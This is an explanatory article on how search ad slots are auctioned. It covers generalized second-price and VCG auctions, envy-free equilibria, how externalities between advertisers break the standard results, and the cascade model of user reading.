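# Ad slot auctions when advertisers care who else is shown

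## How ad slots are auctioned and what an envy-free equilibrium is

Search engines, online shops and app stores earn much of their revenue by showing ads next to the results a user asked for. A page has only a few places for ads, called slots, and those near the top are worth more because users click on them more. Platforms therefore auction the slots. Each time a user types a query, software compares the bids of the advertisers who want to reach that user, chooses and orders the ads, and sets the prices.

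Economists and computer scientists have studied these auctions since the mid-2000s, mostly assuming that an advertiser cares only about its own slot. Advertisers often care about the other slots too. A hotel may get fewer clicks when a cheaper hotel appears above it, and the clicks it does get may come from people who are only comparing prices. When what other bidders receive affects one bidder's payoff, economists call the effect an externality. Models of externalities in ad auctions start from the theory without them and change part of it.

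### Slots, clicks and bids

The standard model comes from Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2007), *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*. Each slot brings a known number of clicks per hour. Each advertiser puts a fixed money value on a click, roughly the profit it expects from a user who arrives at its website. An advertiser's payoff is its clicks times its value per click, minus what it pays. The model assumes that the clicks a slot brings do not depend on which ads fill it or the other slots, and that a click is worth the same to an advertiser whichever slot it comes from.

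Their running example has two slots and three advertisers. The top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the second slot gets 100. Advertisers 1, 2 and 3 value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The efficient outcome is the one with the highest total value to the bidders. It puts advertiser 1 on top and advertiser 2 below, for a total value of 200 × $10 + 100 × $4 = $2,400 an hour.

GoTo, later called Overture, ran the earliest auctions of this kind in 1997. Advertisers bid an amount per click for a keyword, the highest bid got the top slot, and everyone paid their own bid. In the example, the bids never settle. If advertiser 2 bids $2.01 to be sure of a slot, advertiser 1 needs only $2.02 to stay above it, advertiser 2 then does better with $2.03, and so on. At about $3, advertiser 2 gains by dropping back to $2.01 for the lower slot, advertiser 1 lowers its bid too, and the bids start rising again.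 *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction* (Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz, 2024) describes such cycles in GoTo's auctions. Advertisers had reason to spend money on bidding robots, and those with faster robots had the advantage.

### The generalized second-price auction

Google responded in February 2002 with the generalized second-price auction, or GSP. The search engine ranks the ads by bid and charges each winner, per click, the least that keeps its slot, rather than its own bid. In the simplest version, this price is the bid of the ad just below, plus a cent that is usually left out of the theory. Suppose the three advertisers bid their true values. Advertiser 1 gets the top slot at $4 a click and pays $800 an hour. Advertiser 2 gets the second slot at $2 a click and pays $200 an hour. Neither can do better by changing its bid, and advertiser 3 could win a slot only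 by paying more than its value.

Google also multiplies each bid by a quality score, originally an estimate of the ad's click-through rate (the probability that a user who sees the ad clicks it), and ranks ads by the product. An ad with twice the quality of the one below it then pays half that ad's bid. Edelman and colleagues show that this weighting changes little in the theory. If an ad's clicks equal a slot factor times an advertiser factor, the weighted auction is the unweighted one with every bid and value rescaled, so the algebra from here on omits the weights.

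GSP is still the common rule. According to Google's help page *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* (as of 2026), an advertiser pays what is needed to clear Google's minimum thresholds and beat the ad ranked just below, though competitors further down also affect the price. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz list Amazon's sponsored products and Apple's App Store among other users of GSP. They note that AdSense, through which Google places ads on other publishers' sites, has moved to a first-price auction. According to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025), a US federal court in 2025 ordered Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions, as part of remedies lasting six years.

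### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

Economists compare GSP with an older design, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Under VCG, the seller picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each bidder the loss its presence causes the others.

In the example, advertiser 1 pushes advertiser 2 from the top slot to the second, so advertiser 2 loses 100 clicks at $4 each, or $400. It also pushes advertiser 3 off the page, so advertiser 3 loses 100 clicks at $2 each, or $200. Advertiser 1 therefore pays $600. Advertiser 2 harms only advertiser 3, and pays $200. Revenue is $800, compared with $1,000 under GSP with the same bids.

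Advertiser 1 pays less under VCG because VCG charges $4 each for the 100 clicks that advertiser 2 would have gained if advertiser 1 were absent, and $2 each for the 100 that advertiser 3 would have gained. GSP charges $4 each for all 200. For any set of bids, every winner pays at least as much under GSP as under VCG. With a single slot, both rules are the same as an ordinary second-price auction.

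But bidders adjust their bids when the rule changes. Under VCG, bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do, because a bidder that pays for exactly the harm it causes is best off when total value is highest. Truthful bidding is not always best under GSP. Edelman and colleagues show this by raising the second slot's clicks from 100 to 199. If all three advertisers bid truthfully, advertiser 1 pays $4 a click for the top slot and makes (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200. If it bids $3, it drops to the second slot, pays $2 a click and makes (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592. It gives up one click but saves $2 on each of the rest. Under VCG, the top slot would cost it only $4 more than the second, for the one extra click, so it would have no reason to lower its bid.

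### Nash equilibrium and its waste

A bidder in a GSP auction has to consider the other bids, so the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of bids from which no bidder gains by changing its own bid alone. Edelman and colleagues look for the Nash equilibria of a single auction in which all the advertisers know each other's values. Real advertisers bid against each other repeatedly and at first know only their own values, but the repeated game has too many equilibria to predict much. Advertisers also learn about one another over time, and once the bids stop changing, each must be a best reply to the others, because otherwise some advertiser would change its bid.

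Even the single auction has many equilibria, and some of them put the wrong ad on top. *Position Auctions* (Varian, 2005) traces this to an asymmetry in the rule. To move down, a bidder only has to beat the price paid by the holder of the lower slot. To move up, the bidder has to beat the bid of the holder of the upper slot, which may be much higher than the price that holder pays.

For example, suppose the same three advertisers compete but the second slot gets 160 clicks (the numbers are an illustration, not Varian's). Advertiser 2 bids $4, advertiser 1 bids $2.20 and advertiser 3 bids $2. Advertiser 2 gets the top slot at $2.20 a click and makes 1.80 × 200 = $360, more than the $320 it would make in the second slot at $2 a click. Advertiser 1 gets the second slot and makes 8 × 160 = $1,280. To move up, it would have to pay $4 a click and would make only 6 × 200 = $1,200. Advertiser 3 could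 get a slot only at a loss. Nobody wants to move, even though the advertiser who values a click at $4 is above the one who values it at $10. Total value is 200 × 4 + 160 × 10 = $2,400, compared with $2,640 in the efficient outcome.

The price of anarchy measures this waste. It is the total value of the efficient outcome divided by that of the worst equilibrium. In this small auction it is 2,640 / 2,400 = 1.1, as long as nobody bids above their own value. *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2012) proves that it cannot exceed 1.282 in any GSP auction where bidders know each other's values and submit fixed rather than random bids, regardless of the number of slots and advertisers. Equilibria in these auctions therefore lose at most 22% of the attainable value. The bound is nearly tight, because the paper also gives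 an example with three advertisers and a ratio of 1.259. If advertisers are unsure of each other's values and of the quality scores, the bound rises to 2.927.

These results depend on the ban on overbidding. Without it, even a second-price auction for one slot has an equilibrium in which a bidder with a tiny value bids far more than the slot is worth to anyone, and everyone else bids zero because they have no reason to compete.

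### Locally envy-free equilibrium

Edelman and colleagues want to discard equilibria like the one with the $4 advertiser on top, because a bidder can do more than reply to the current bids. It can also raise its bid without overtaking the advertiser above. Its own price stays the same, since that depends on the bid below it, but the advertiser above pays more. The most that advertiser can do to retaliate is bid just under the aggressor. The two then swap places, and the aggressor pays about what the other advertiser was paying for the upper slot. If the aggressor prefers this to its old slot, the threat of retaliation won't deter it from raising its bid, and the bids will change. So once the bids have settled, no advertiser should want to trade places with the one above.

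In the 160-click example, advertiser 1 can break the wasteful equilibrium by raising its bid from $2.20 to $2.45. Advertiser 2 now makes 1.55 × 200 = $310 in the top slot, less than the $320 it could make in the second slot, so it drops its bid to $2.44. Advertiser 1 then gets the top slot at $2.44 a click and makes $1,512, up from $1,280.

For the formal definition, number the slots from the top. Let xᵢ be the clicks in slot i, vᵢ the value per click of the advertiser who holds it, and Pᵢ that advertiser's total payment. A Nash equilibrium is locally envy-free if, for every slot below the top one,

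xᵢvᵢ − Pᵢ ≥ xᵢ₋₁vᵢ − Pᵢ₋₁

The left side is the advertiser's current payoff. The right side is the payoff it would get by swapping places with the advertiser one slot above and making that advertiser's total payment, while everyone else stays put. The inequality also applies to the highest losing bidder, whose slot is treated as having no clicks and no payment. In the 160-click equilibrium, advertiser 1 fails the test, with $1,280 on the left and 2,000 − 440 = $1,560 on the right. With only one slot, the condition requires the highest losing bidder to bid at least its value, which rules out the equilibrium where everyone gives up and bids zero.

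Varian independently arrived at the same concept and called it symmetric Nash equilibrium. In Varian's version, each advertiser likes its own slot, at its own price, at least as well as any other slot at the price that slot's holder pays. The equilibrium is called symmetric because this condition treats moves up and down the same way. Varian also gives a different reason for expecting such bids, which doesn't involve squeezing a rival. A careful advertiser would bid as high as it can without earning less than it does now if it overtook the ad above and had to pay its full bid. In the original example, where the top slot gets 200 clicks and the second gets 100, advertiser 2 makes (4 − 2) × 100 = $200 in the second slot. It would make the same in the top slot at $3 a click, so it bids $3. Any bid from $3 to $6 would keep the equilibrium symmetric. Above $6, advertiser 1 would rather drop to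 the second slot.

### What the concept delivers

The condition has strong consequences, and the proof of the main one is short. Advertiser 1 does not want the second slot, and advertiser 2 does not want the top one:

x₁v₁ − P₁ ≥ x₂v₁ − P₂

x₂v₂ − P₂ ≥ x₁v₂ − P₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves (x₁ − x₂)(v₁ − v₂) ≥ 0. The top slot has more clicks, so its holder must value a click at least as much as the holder of the second slot. The same holds for every neighbouring pair, so the ads are in order of value and the outcome is efficient. In a plain Nash equilibrium, a bidder moving up would pay the current holder's bid, so the payments don't cancel and the argument fails. Adding inequalities in a chain also shows that an advertiser who does not envy the slot just above does not envy any higher slot, so the local condition is enough.

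Edelman and colleagues then connect these equilibria to a matching problem that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik studied in 1972. Each slot is matched with an advertiser, and the pair produces a value equal to the slot's clicks times the advertiser's value per click. The payment divides this value between them. An assignment is stable if no advertiser and slot could both do better by switching to each other. Every locally envy-free equilibrium produces a stable assignment, and if there are more advertisers than slots, every stable assignment is produced by some locally envy-free equilibrium. Earlier results about stable assignments therefore apply to these equilibria, including the result that one stable assignment is the best for all the advertisers at once and the worst for the seller.

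In that assignment the advertisers pay exactly their VCG payments. In the running example, advertiser 3 would envy the second slot if its holder paid less than 100 × 2 = $200. Advertiser 2 would envy the top slot if its holder paid less than 100 × 4 = $400 more than advertiser 2 does, so the top slot's holder must pay at least $600. These minimum payments are the VCG payments. So every locally envy-free equilibrium of GSP earns the seller at least the VCG revenue, and one earns exactly that.

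| Bids of advertisers 1, 2 and 3 | Top slot pays | Second slot pays | Revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $3, $2 (the VCG outcome) | $600 | $200 | $800 |
| $10, $4, $2 (truthful bids) | $800 | $200 | $1,000 |
| $10, $7, $4 (the highest revenue) | $1,400 | $400 | $1,800 |

All three rows are locally envy-free. The last row requires advertisers 2 and 3 to bid well above their values, a risk they have no reason to take. If nobody overbids, the seller can get at most $1,000 in this example.

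To choose within this range, Edelman and colleagues imagine a clock auction, in which the price rises from zero and advertisers drop out one by one. Each advertiser's drop-out price becomes its bid under the GSP rules. Advertisers need not know each other's values. This game has only one equilibrium in which drop-out prices vary continuously with value, and it yields the VCG payoffs. Advertiser 3 leaves at $2. Advertiser 2 leaves at $3, because at that price the top slot would be worth no more to it than the second slot at $2 a click.

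### How well the argument holds up

Varian checked the theory against prices from Google's own auctions and found that the equilibria fit their basic features reasonably well. In equilibrium, the cost per extra click must rise toward the top of the page. In the first row of the table, the second slot's clicks cost $2 each, and the 100 extra clicks from the top slot cost $4 each. If that cost ever fell, some advertiser would be buying expensive clicks while passing up cheaper ones. The test can reject equilibrium, but because outsiders can't see advertisers' true values, passing it shows only that some set of values would explain the prices.

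The retaliation argument has drawn more criticism. Norman (2019), in *Evolutionary stability in the generalized second-price auction*, reports an objection from Tilman Börgers and colleagues, who find it unclear why a bidder should plan for the case in which the advertiser above lowers its bid. Norman adds that a bidder's payoff doesn't reward it for harming that advertiser. Norman's own solution borrows from evolutionary biology. When the same few advertisers compete repeatedly, a bidding strategy survives if it earns more than rival strategies, so cutting a rival's profit does help. If the whole group bids in every auction and the bid increments are small enough, an equilibrium that is stable in this sense is locally envy-free. The VCG outcome need not be stable, and Norman cites laboratory evidence against it from Yeon-Koo Che, Syngjoo Choi and Jinwoo Kim. Other refinements of Nash equilibrium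 also support local envy-freeness but not necessarily the VCG outcome, so the prediction of an efficient order has better support than the prediction of VCG prices.

Caragiannis and colleagues worry instead that the same auction is never really repeated. Each query comes from a particular user at a particular time and place, the search engine recomputes the quality scores, and the set of rivals changes. Under this uncertainty an efficient equilibrium may not exist, so they bound the efficiency loss over all equilibria rather than assume that bidders reach a good one.

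A more basic limit of GSP is that advertisers submit only one bid per keyword, which describes what they want only if slots differ in nothing but clicks. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that a single bid cannot reflect the possibility that "advertisers care about the allocation of other positions", or that people who click on the fifth ad differ from people who click on the second. They judged these limits too small to justify a more complicated bidding language, partly because Nico Brooks had found in 2004 that purchase rates differ only moderately between positions. But that finding doesn't show whether an advertiser minds who is shown next to it. If it does mind, the swap comparison no longer has a clear answer.

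## Why the comparison fails when a slot's worth depends on the other winners

In the standard model, an advertiser can put a money value on any slot without knowing who else is on the page. If other ads matter to the advertiser, it can only value a whole page, meaning a full list of which ad fills which slot.

Let vᵢ(ω) be what page ω is worth to advertiser i. The standard model sets vᵢ(ω) = xₛvᵢ, where s is the slot that i holds on ω, so all pages that give i the same slot are worth the same to it. An externality exists whenever two such pages differ in worth. Externalities make preferences much harder to describe. With ten advertisers and four slots, each advertiser appears on 2,016 of the possible full pages. The standard model needs only one number per advertiser, the value of a click, to describe its preferences over all these pages, while the most general model with externalities needs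 a separate number for each page.

Suppose the top slot gets 100 clicks an hour and the second gets 40. Advertiser A is a hotel, B is a cheaper hotel on the same street, and C rents out cars. A click is worth $10 to A if B is absent and $4 if B is on the page, because many of A's visitors then compare prices and book with B. A click is always worth $6 to B and $5 to C. The efficient page has A on top and C below, for a total value of 100 × $10 + 40 × $5 = $1,200 an hour.

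### Fewer clicks or less valuable clicks

Constantin, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *On Expressing Value Externalities in Position Auctions*, distinguish two ways other ads can matter. A quantity externality changes how many clicks an ad gets, while a value externality changes what a click is worth to the advertiser. The example has a value externality, since A gets 100 clicks in the top slot with or without B. A search engine can observe quantity externalities in its click records, but value externalities are private, so advertisers have to report them, and they can't do that with a single bid per keyword.

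The distinction affects bidding even when it doesn't change what a page is worth. Suppose a click is always worth $10 to A, but B's presence cuts A's clicks by 60%, from 100 to 40 in the top slot and from 40 to 16 in the second. Every page has the same total value as before, but A pays per click, so it now pays for fewer clicks when B is there. If everyone bids truthfully ($10, $6 and $5) under GSP, A gets the top slot, B gets the second, and A makes (10 − 6) × 40 = $160. No advertiser can gain by changing its bid, since A would make only $80 in the second slot, and B and C could move up only by paying more than a click is worth to them. But the page is worth 400 + 240 = $640, the lowest total of the six possible full pages.

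In the original version, where B lowers the value of A's clicks, A would pay $6 per click for 100 clicks worth $4 each and lose $200, so it would not bid that high. The page would be different, although the advertisers' values for every page are the same. The rest of the example uses the original version.

### An equilibrium that passes the local test

Suppose B bids $6, C bids $5 and A bids $4. B gets the top slot at $5 a click and makes $100. C gets the second slot at $4 a click and makes $40. A gets nothing.

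These bids are a Nash equilibrium. B would make $80 in the second slot, less than it makes now. To move up, C would have to pay $6 a click for clicks worth $5. A would have to outbid C and pay $5 a click for the second slot, or outbid B and pay $6 a click for the top slot. Either way, B would still be on the page, so A's clicks would be worth only $4.

The page is worth $600 + $200 = $800. The efficient page is worth 1.5 times as much, although no advertiser has bid more than a click is worth to it on the current page. In the standard model, the bound that Caragiannis and colleagues proved would rule out any ratio above 1.282.

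The equilibrium is also locally envy-free. If A took C's slot at C's price, it would pay $160 for 40 clicks worth $4 each and gain nothing. If C took B's slot at B's price, it would pay $500 for clicks worth $500 and make nothing, instead of the $40 it makes now. In the standard model, these two checks would be enough to show that nobody envies anyone and that the page is efficient. But if A replaced B at B's price of $5 a click, the page would show A and C, A's clicks would be worth $10 each, and A would gain (10 − 5) × 100 = $500.

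The proof that local tests are enough assumes that each bidder has a single value per click. The 60 extra clicks in the top slot cost $340 more but are worth only $300 to C, so C rejects them. Varian reasons that a bidder who values a click less than C does must reject them too. This step fails for A, who values a click at $4 beside B, which is less than C's $5, but at $10 if B is gone.

### Three meanings of wanting another bidder's slot

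The comparison "I would rather have your slot at your price" doesn't specify what happens to the other bidder. In a swap, the two bidders trade places and everyone else stays put, so if both were already on the page, only the order of the ads changes. In a replacement, a losing bidder takes a winner's slot and the winner leaves the page, so the set of ads shown changes too. A bidder could also consider what would actually happen if it changed its bid. Under GSP, the bidder it overtakes usually moves down one slot and stays on the page.

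The answers can be very different. Suppose A is in the second slot and B is in the top slot, bidding $6 a click and paying $5.

| How A gets the top slot | Where B goes | A's value per click | Price per click | A's payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B swap | Second slot | $4 | $5 | −$100 |
| A replaces B | Off the page | $10 | $5 | $500 |
| A outbids B | Second slot | $4 | $6 | −$200 |

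In the standard model the first two rows would be identical, because A would not care where B went. The last row would differ from them only in price.

Constantin and colleagues point out that the usual definition of envy-freeness is "not specific" about what happens to the rest of the page, so they add this to the definition. They have bidders with a slot make the swap comparison and bidders without one make the replacement comparison, and they defend both with the retaliation argument from the standard theory.

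Under plain GSP that story does not work for A. To raise B's price, A has to bid more than C's $5, say $5.90. That bid puts A in the second slot, where it pays $5 for clicks worth $4 and loses $40. If B retaliates by bidding $5.89, B drops to the second slot, and A gets the top slot at $5.89 a click and loses $189. A wants B off the page, but that would happen only if B bid less than C, which B has no reason to do. The story fits better in the auction that Constantin and colleagues design, where a winner can keep a named rival off the page, although even there envy-free bids need not be a Nash equilibrium. Researchers who study fair division face the same choice between comparisons.

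Another response is to not use envy when there are externalities. Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *Computational Analysis of Perfect-Information Position Auctions*, computed Nash equilibria for thousands of simulated auctions with five bidders each, drawing the bidders' values from four models without externalities and three with them. They used envy to choose among equilibria only in the first four models, because the definition of envy as a wish to exchange slots and payments does not cover externalities. They also found that revenue depends heavily on which equilibrium the bidders reach, so a model with externalities predicts a wider range of revenues when there is no usable notion of envy to narrow the equilibria.

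### No slot prices support the efficient page

In the standard model, the seller can post a price for each slot at which every bidder is content with what it has. No such prices exist for the efficient page in the example. B is off the page and would pay up to $6 a click for the second slot, so the price must be at least $6 to keep B from wanting it, but C, which holds that slot, can pay at most $5.

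The other five full pages fail in the same way. For each page, the table shows the bidder left out, a winner it would like to replace, and the most each would pay per click for the slot.

| Top slot, second slot | Total value | Left out | Would replace | Winner pays at most | Outsider pays up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | $1,200 | B | C | $5 | $6 |
| C, A | $900 | B | C | $5 | $6 |
| B, C | $800 | A | B | $6 | $10 |
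| B, A | $760 | C | A | $4 | $5 |
| C, B | $740 | A | B | $6 | $10 |
| A, B | $640 | C | A | $4 | $5 |

The comparison fails because the advertisers' preferences form a cycle, regardless of the order of the slots. B would pay more than C to appear beside A, A would pay more than B to appear beside C, and C would pay more than A to appear beside B. Whichever two ads are on the page, the third advertiser can outbid one of them. If each bidder had a single value per click, the two highest values would win and the cycle could not arise.

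The seller can avoid the cycle by leaving a slot empty. It can show A alone in the top slot at a price between $6 and $10 a click and refuse to sell the second slot for less than $6. No advertiser then envies another, but the page is worth $1,000 instead of $1,200, and C would pay for the empty slot.

GSP does have a Nash equilibrium with the efficient page, but only if C bids at least $6, which is more than a click is worth to it. Suppose A bids $10, C bids $6 and B bids $4. C gets the second slot for $4 a click, and B would have to pay $6 to take it, so B stays out. But B can raise its bid to $5.90 and still pay nothing. C would then pay $5.90 for clicks worth $5, so it would lower its bid and B would get the slot next to A. The local test is meant to exclude fragile equilibria like this one, but here that also excludes the efficient page.

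### Envy-free outcomes can be inefficient

In the standard model, every envy-free outcome is efficient. The proof in *Bidding to the Top* (Aggarwal, Feldman and Muthukrishnan, 2006) shows where this result depends on other ads not mattering. The proof moves each bidder from its slot on an envy-free page to its slot on an efficient one, treating being off the page as a slot with no clicks and no price. Since no bidder envies another, none gains by moving at the current prices, so each bidder's gain in value is at most the increase in its payment. The bidders only exchange slots, so the changes in payment add up to zero. Total value therefore cannot rise, and the envy-free page was already efficient.

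The argument adds up moves that the bidders have judged one at a time. This is valid only if a slot is worth the same to a bidder whether it moves alone or everyone moves. With externalities, there can be a page where no bidder gains by moving alone, even though two moves together would produce a much better page.

For example, suppose C is also a cheap hotel, so that A's clicks fall to $4 if either B or C is on the page. Add advertiser D, a second full-price hotel with the same values as A, where A and D do not harm each other. B bids $6, C bids $5, and A and D bid $4 each. B and C win the slots, pay $5 and $4 a click, and pass the swap test. If A or D replaced B, C would still be there, so the newcomer would pay $5 a click for clicks worth $4. If A or D replaced C, B would still be there, so the newcomer would pay $4 a click for clicks worth $4. The equilibrium is therefore envy-free under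 both the swap and the replacement comparisons. Both slots are full and the page is worth $800. A page with A and D would be worth 1,000 + 400 = $1,400, but neither gains by entering alone.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves outcome can cause envy

VCG still finds the efficient page if A can report both of its values. In the original example, it shows A on top and C below. Without A, the best page would have B on top and C below, for $800. With A on the page, the others get only C's $200, so A pays 800 − 200 = $600. Without C, the best choice would be to show A alone for $1,000, since adding B would reduce A's value by more than B would gain. A still gets $1,000 when C is shown, so C harms nobody and pays nothing.

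B therefore envies C, since it would gain 40 × $6 = $240 by taking C's slot for free. In the standard model VCG never causes such envy, and Aggarwal and colleagues prove this for losing bidders. If a losing bidder replaces a winner, the new page is one the seller could have chosen without that winner, so the winner's VCG payment must be at least what the slot is worth to the losing bidder. If B replaced C in a standard auction, total value would rise by 40 × (6 − 5) = $40. In the example the same substitution also cuts A's value from $1,000 to $400, and total value falls from $1,200 to $640.

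The seller would not offer B the slot at C's price. To appear below A, B would have to pay $800 for the harm it causes, which is the $1,200 that the others get without it minus the $400 that A would get beside it. In the standard model, the VCG payments can be read as one price per slot for all bidders, but here the same slot would cost C nothing and B $800. The efficient outcome depends on charging different bidders different prices for one slot, while the usual envy test compares bidders at one price.

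B's envy gives the seller no reason to change the page, because the VCG outcome is in the core, which means that no group of bidders and the seller could do better by dealing among themselves. The seller receives $600, A keeps $400 and C keeps $200. The best page with only B and C is worth $800, which the seller and C already get between them, and the best page with only A and B is worth $1,000, which the seller and A already get.

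In the market that Shapley and Shubik studied, each participant buys or sells one unit, and the core outcomes are exactly those that some list of prices supports. A search engine, by contrast, owns all the slots, so it can weigh A's loss from appearing with B against B's offer. If the second slot had a separate owner, that owner would choose B, who would pay up to $6 a click, over C, who would pay at most $5, and A would bear the loss.

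### Two complications that leave envy intact

Advertisers can have complicated preferences about slots without causing any of these problems. Varian notes that the VCG payments are the lowest supporting prices even if each bidder has an arbitrary value for each slot. The only requirement is that a bidder's value depends on its own slot and not on who gets the others.

Aggarwal and colleagues study a case like this, in which each advertiser accepts only the top few slots. For example, a brand may want one of the top two slots or none. Their auction sells the slots one at a time from the top. For each slot, the highest bidder among those who would accept it wins, pays the second-highest of those bids per click, and leaves the auction. A bidder who wins no slot still affects the prices of the slots it would have accepted.

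Suppose the slots get 101 and 100 clicks. A brand accepts only the top slot and values a click at $1. A shop accepts either slot and values a click at $2. If both bid truthfully, the shop wins the top slot and the second stays empty, for a total value of $202. The efficient page puts the brand on top and the shop below, for a total value of 101 + 200 = $301. In one equilibrium with this page, the shop bids about two cents and the brand bids more, so the brand pays $2 in total for the top slot and the shop gets the second slot for free. The shop makes $200, and it would also make 202 − 2 = $200 in the top slot at the brand's price. The brand does not want the second slot at any price. Each can judge the other's slot without considering where the other would go.

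Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, for such advertisers, the auction always has an envy-free equilibrium with the VCG slots and payments, that no other envy-free equilibrium is better for any advertiser, and that every envy-free equilibrium is efficient. If everyone bids truthfully, as in the example, the order of the bids differs from the efficient order, but advertisers can adjust their bids.

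The result stops holding if advertisers can also refuse the top slots. Aggarwal and colleagues give an example with three slots that get 100, 99 and 98 clicks. One advertiser accepts only the top slot and values a click at $3, another accepts only the lower two and values a click at $2, and the last accepts any slot and values a click at $1. The VCG outcome puts them in that order, at total prices of $2, $1 and nothing. The last advertiser is the only other bidder for each of the top two slots, so its bid has to set both prices. It would need to bid two cents a click to set the first price and about one cent to set the second. VCG prices still exist and cause no envy, but one bid per advertiser can't produce them.

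Cavallo and Wilkens (2014), in *GSP with General Independent Click-Through-Rates*, find the same difficulty in a more general model of clicks. In the standard model, if the top slot brings one ad twice as many clicks as the second slot, it does so for every ad. Their model lets each ad have its own click-through rate in each slot, but that rate does not depend on which ads are in the other slots. They extend GSP by selling the slots in order from the top, with each bidder's offer for a slot equal to its bid times its own clicks there.

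In one of their examples, three advertisers each value a click at $1. The table gives each advertiser's clicks per 1,000 times its ad appears on the page.

| Advertiser | Clicks in the top slot | Clicks in the second slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 500 |
| 2 | 500 | 400 |
| 3 | 600 | 100 |

The efficient page has advertiser 1 on top and advertiser 2 below, for a total value of $1,300. Their VCG payments are $600 and $200, respectively. At these prices, advertiser 1 makes a profit of $300 and would make the same in the second slot. Advertiser 2 makes $200 and would lose money on top. Advertiser 3 could only break even on top and would lose money below. No advertiser envies another, and we can check this without specifying who would move where.

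But no bids in this version of GSP lead to an efficient and envy-free result. Advertiser 3 is the only competitor for the second slot, so its bid sets the price of that slot. If it bids less than $1, it envies advertiser 2. If it bids $1 or more, the top slot costs at least $500 more than the second, because advertiser 3 gets 500 more clicks in the top slot. Advertiser 1 gets only 400 more clicks from the top slot, so it envies advertiser 2.

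Cavallo and Wilkens prove that with two slots and three bidders, if the top slot's advantage is larger for one advertiser than for the other two, some values per click make the VCG outcome unreachable. Every two-slot auction with a unique efficient page still has an efficient Nash equilibrium if the auction breaks ties in the right way. Other equilibria can be less efficient than in the standard model, with a price of anarchy of up to 2. With three or more slots, no tie-breaking rule that ignores the bids guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

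Their remedy is to let advertisers bid separately for each slot and to sell the slots in a suitable order. The resulting auction always has an equilibrium with the VCG outcome, because supporting prices exist and the only obstacle was the restriction to a single bid. Separate bids would not help A, because B would still offer more than C can for the slot below A, and A would still have no way to bid for B's absence.

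## Users who read the ads from the top and may stop

When rivals only take clicks away, the platform can measure the harm, so an advertiser does not have to report it. The best-known model of this effect, called a quantity externality, is the cascade model, in which a user reads the ads from the top and may stop after any of them, perhaps because an ad has met the user's need or because the ads have become annoying. The number of clicks an ad gets therefore depends on which ads are above it.

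### The cascade model

Aggarwal, Feldman and colleagues (2008), in *Sponsored Search Auctions with Markovian Users*, three of whom had also written *Bidding to the Top*, describe each ad by two probabilities. A user who looks at ad i clicks it with probability pᵢ and goes on to look at the next ad with probability qᵢ. If a click is worth vᵢ to the advertiser, a look is worth eᵢ = pᵢvᵢ. Kempe and Mahdian proposed the same model independently in the same year. With ads 1, 2, 3 and so on from the top, the page's total value per user is

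e₁ + q₁(e₂ + q₂(e₃ + …))

In the standard model, the slot factor in an ad's clicks is a fixed number. Here it is the chance that the user reaches the slot, which is the product of the continuation probabilities q of all the ads above. Ads further down the page don't affect an ad's clicks. Clicking and reading on may be correlated, since a user who clicks and buys something may never come back to the list, but the results still hold because they depend only on expected values.

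Each advertiser's only private information is still its value per click. The platform can estimate the p's and q's from its click records, so it needs only one bid per keyword from each advertiser to find the efficient page, and truthful bidding is still best under VCG.

To find the best order, take two neighbouring ads, i above j. For each user who reaches the upper one, they contribute eᵢ + qᵢeⱼ. In the opposite order they contribute eⱼ + qⱼeᵢ. Either way, a share qᵢqⱼ of those users reads on, so the ads below are unaffected. Ad i therefore belongs on top if

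eᵢ + qᵢeⱼ ≥ eⱼ + qⱼeᵢ, which is the same as eᵢ / (1 − qᵢ) ≥ eⱼ / (1 − qⱼ)

If the page has room for every ad, the efficient page ranks the ads from highest to lowest by vᵢpᵢ / (1 − qᵢ), the ad's adjusted value. Since 1 − qᵢ is the chance that a user who looks at the ad stops there, the adjusted value is what the ad earns, on average, per user who stops at it. Users who stop don't see the ads below, so the ads that earn the most per user lost go first.

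Suppose users click every ad they see. Advertiser Y values a click at $3, and 80% of users read on after its ad. Advertiser X values a click at $4, but only 50% read on. With Y on top, the page is worth 3 + 0.8 × 4 = $6.20 per user. With X on top, it is worth 4 + 0.5 × 3 = $5.50. Y's adjusted value is 3 / 0.2 = $15 and X's is 4 / 0.5 = $8, so Y should be on top. GSP with the usual quality weights would rank X first if both bid truthfully, because X values a click more.

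### Why a short page is harder

The ranking determines the order of the ads on the page but not which ads to show. Aggarwal and colleagues show this with an example of three ads and two slots.

| Ad | Value of a look | Chance that the user reads on | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 0.75 | $4.00 |
| 2 | $2.00 | 0.20 | $2.50 |
| 3 | $0.85 | 0.80 | $4.25 |

With two slots, the efficient page has ad 1 above ad 2, for 1 + 0.75 × 2 = $2.50 per user. Ranking by value per look puts ad 2 above ad 1, for 2 + 0.2 × 1 = $2.20. Taking the two highest adjusted values puts ad 3 above ad 1, for 0.85 + 0.8 × 1 = $1.65. An ad can have a high adjusted value mainly because users are likely to keep reading after it, which adds nothing in the last slot. With a third slot, the efficient order is 3, 1, 2, so ad 3 moves from off the page to the top.

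Trying every possible page would take too long when many advertisers compete, but dynamic programming avoids this by solving small versions of the problem and reusing the answers. First sort the ads by adjusted value. Let F(i, j) be the most that slots j and below can earn from a user who reaches slot j, using only ads from the ith place in the sorted list onward. The next ad in the list either goes into slot j or stays off the page, so

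F(i, j) = max{ eᵢ + qᵢ F(i + 1, j + 1), F(i + 1, j) }

In the example, the sorted list is 3, 1, 2. Ad 2, worth $2, is the best choice for the lower slot whichever ads remain. For the upper slot, ad 1 followed by ad 2 earns 1 + 0.75 × 2 = $2.50, and ad 3 followed by ad 2 earns 0.85 + 0.8 × 2 = $2.45, so the program skips ad 3. After sorting, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of ads times the number of slots.

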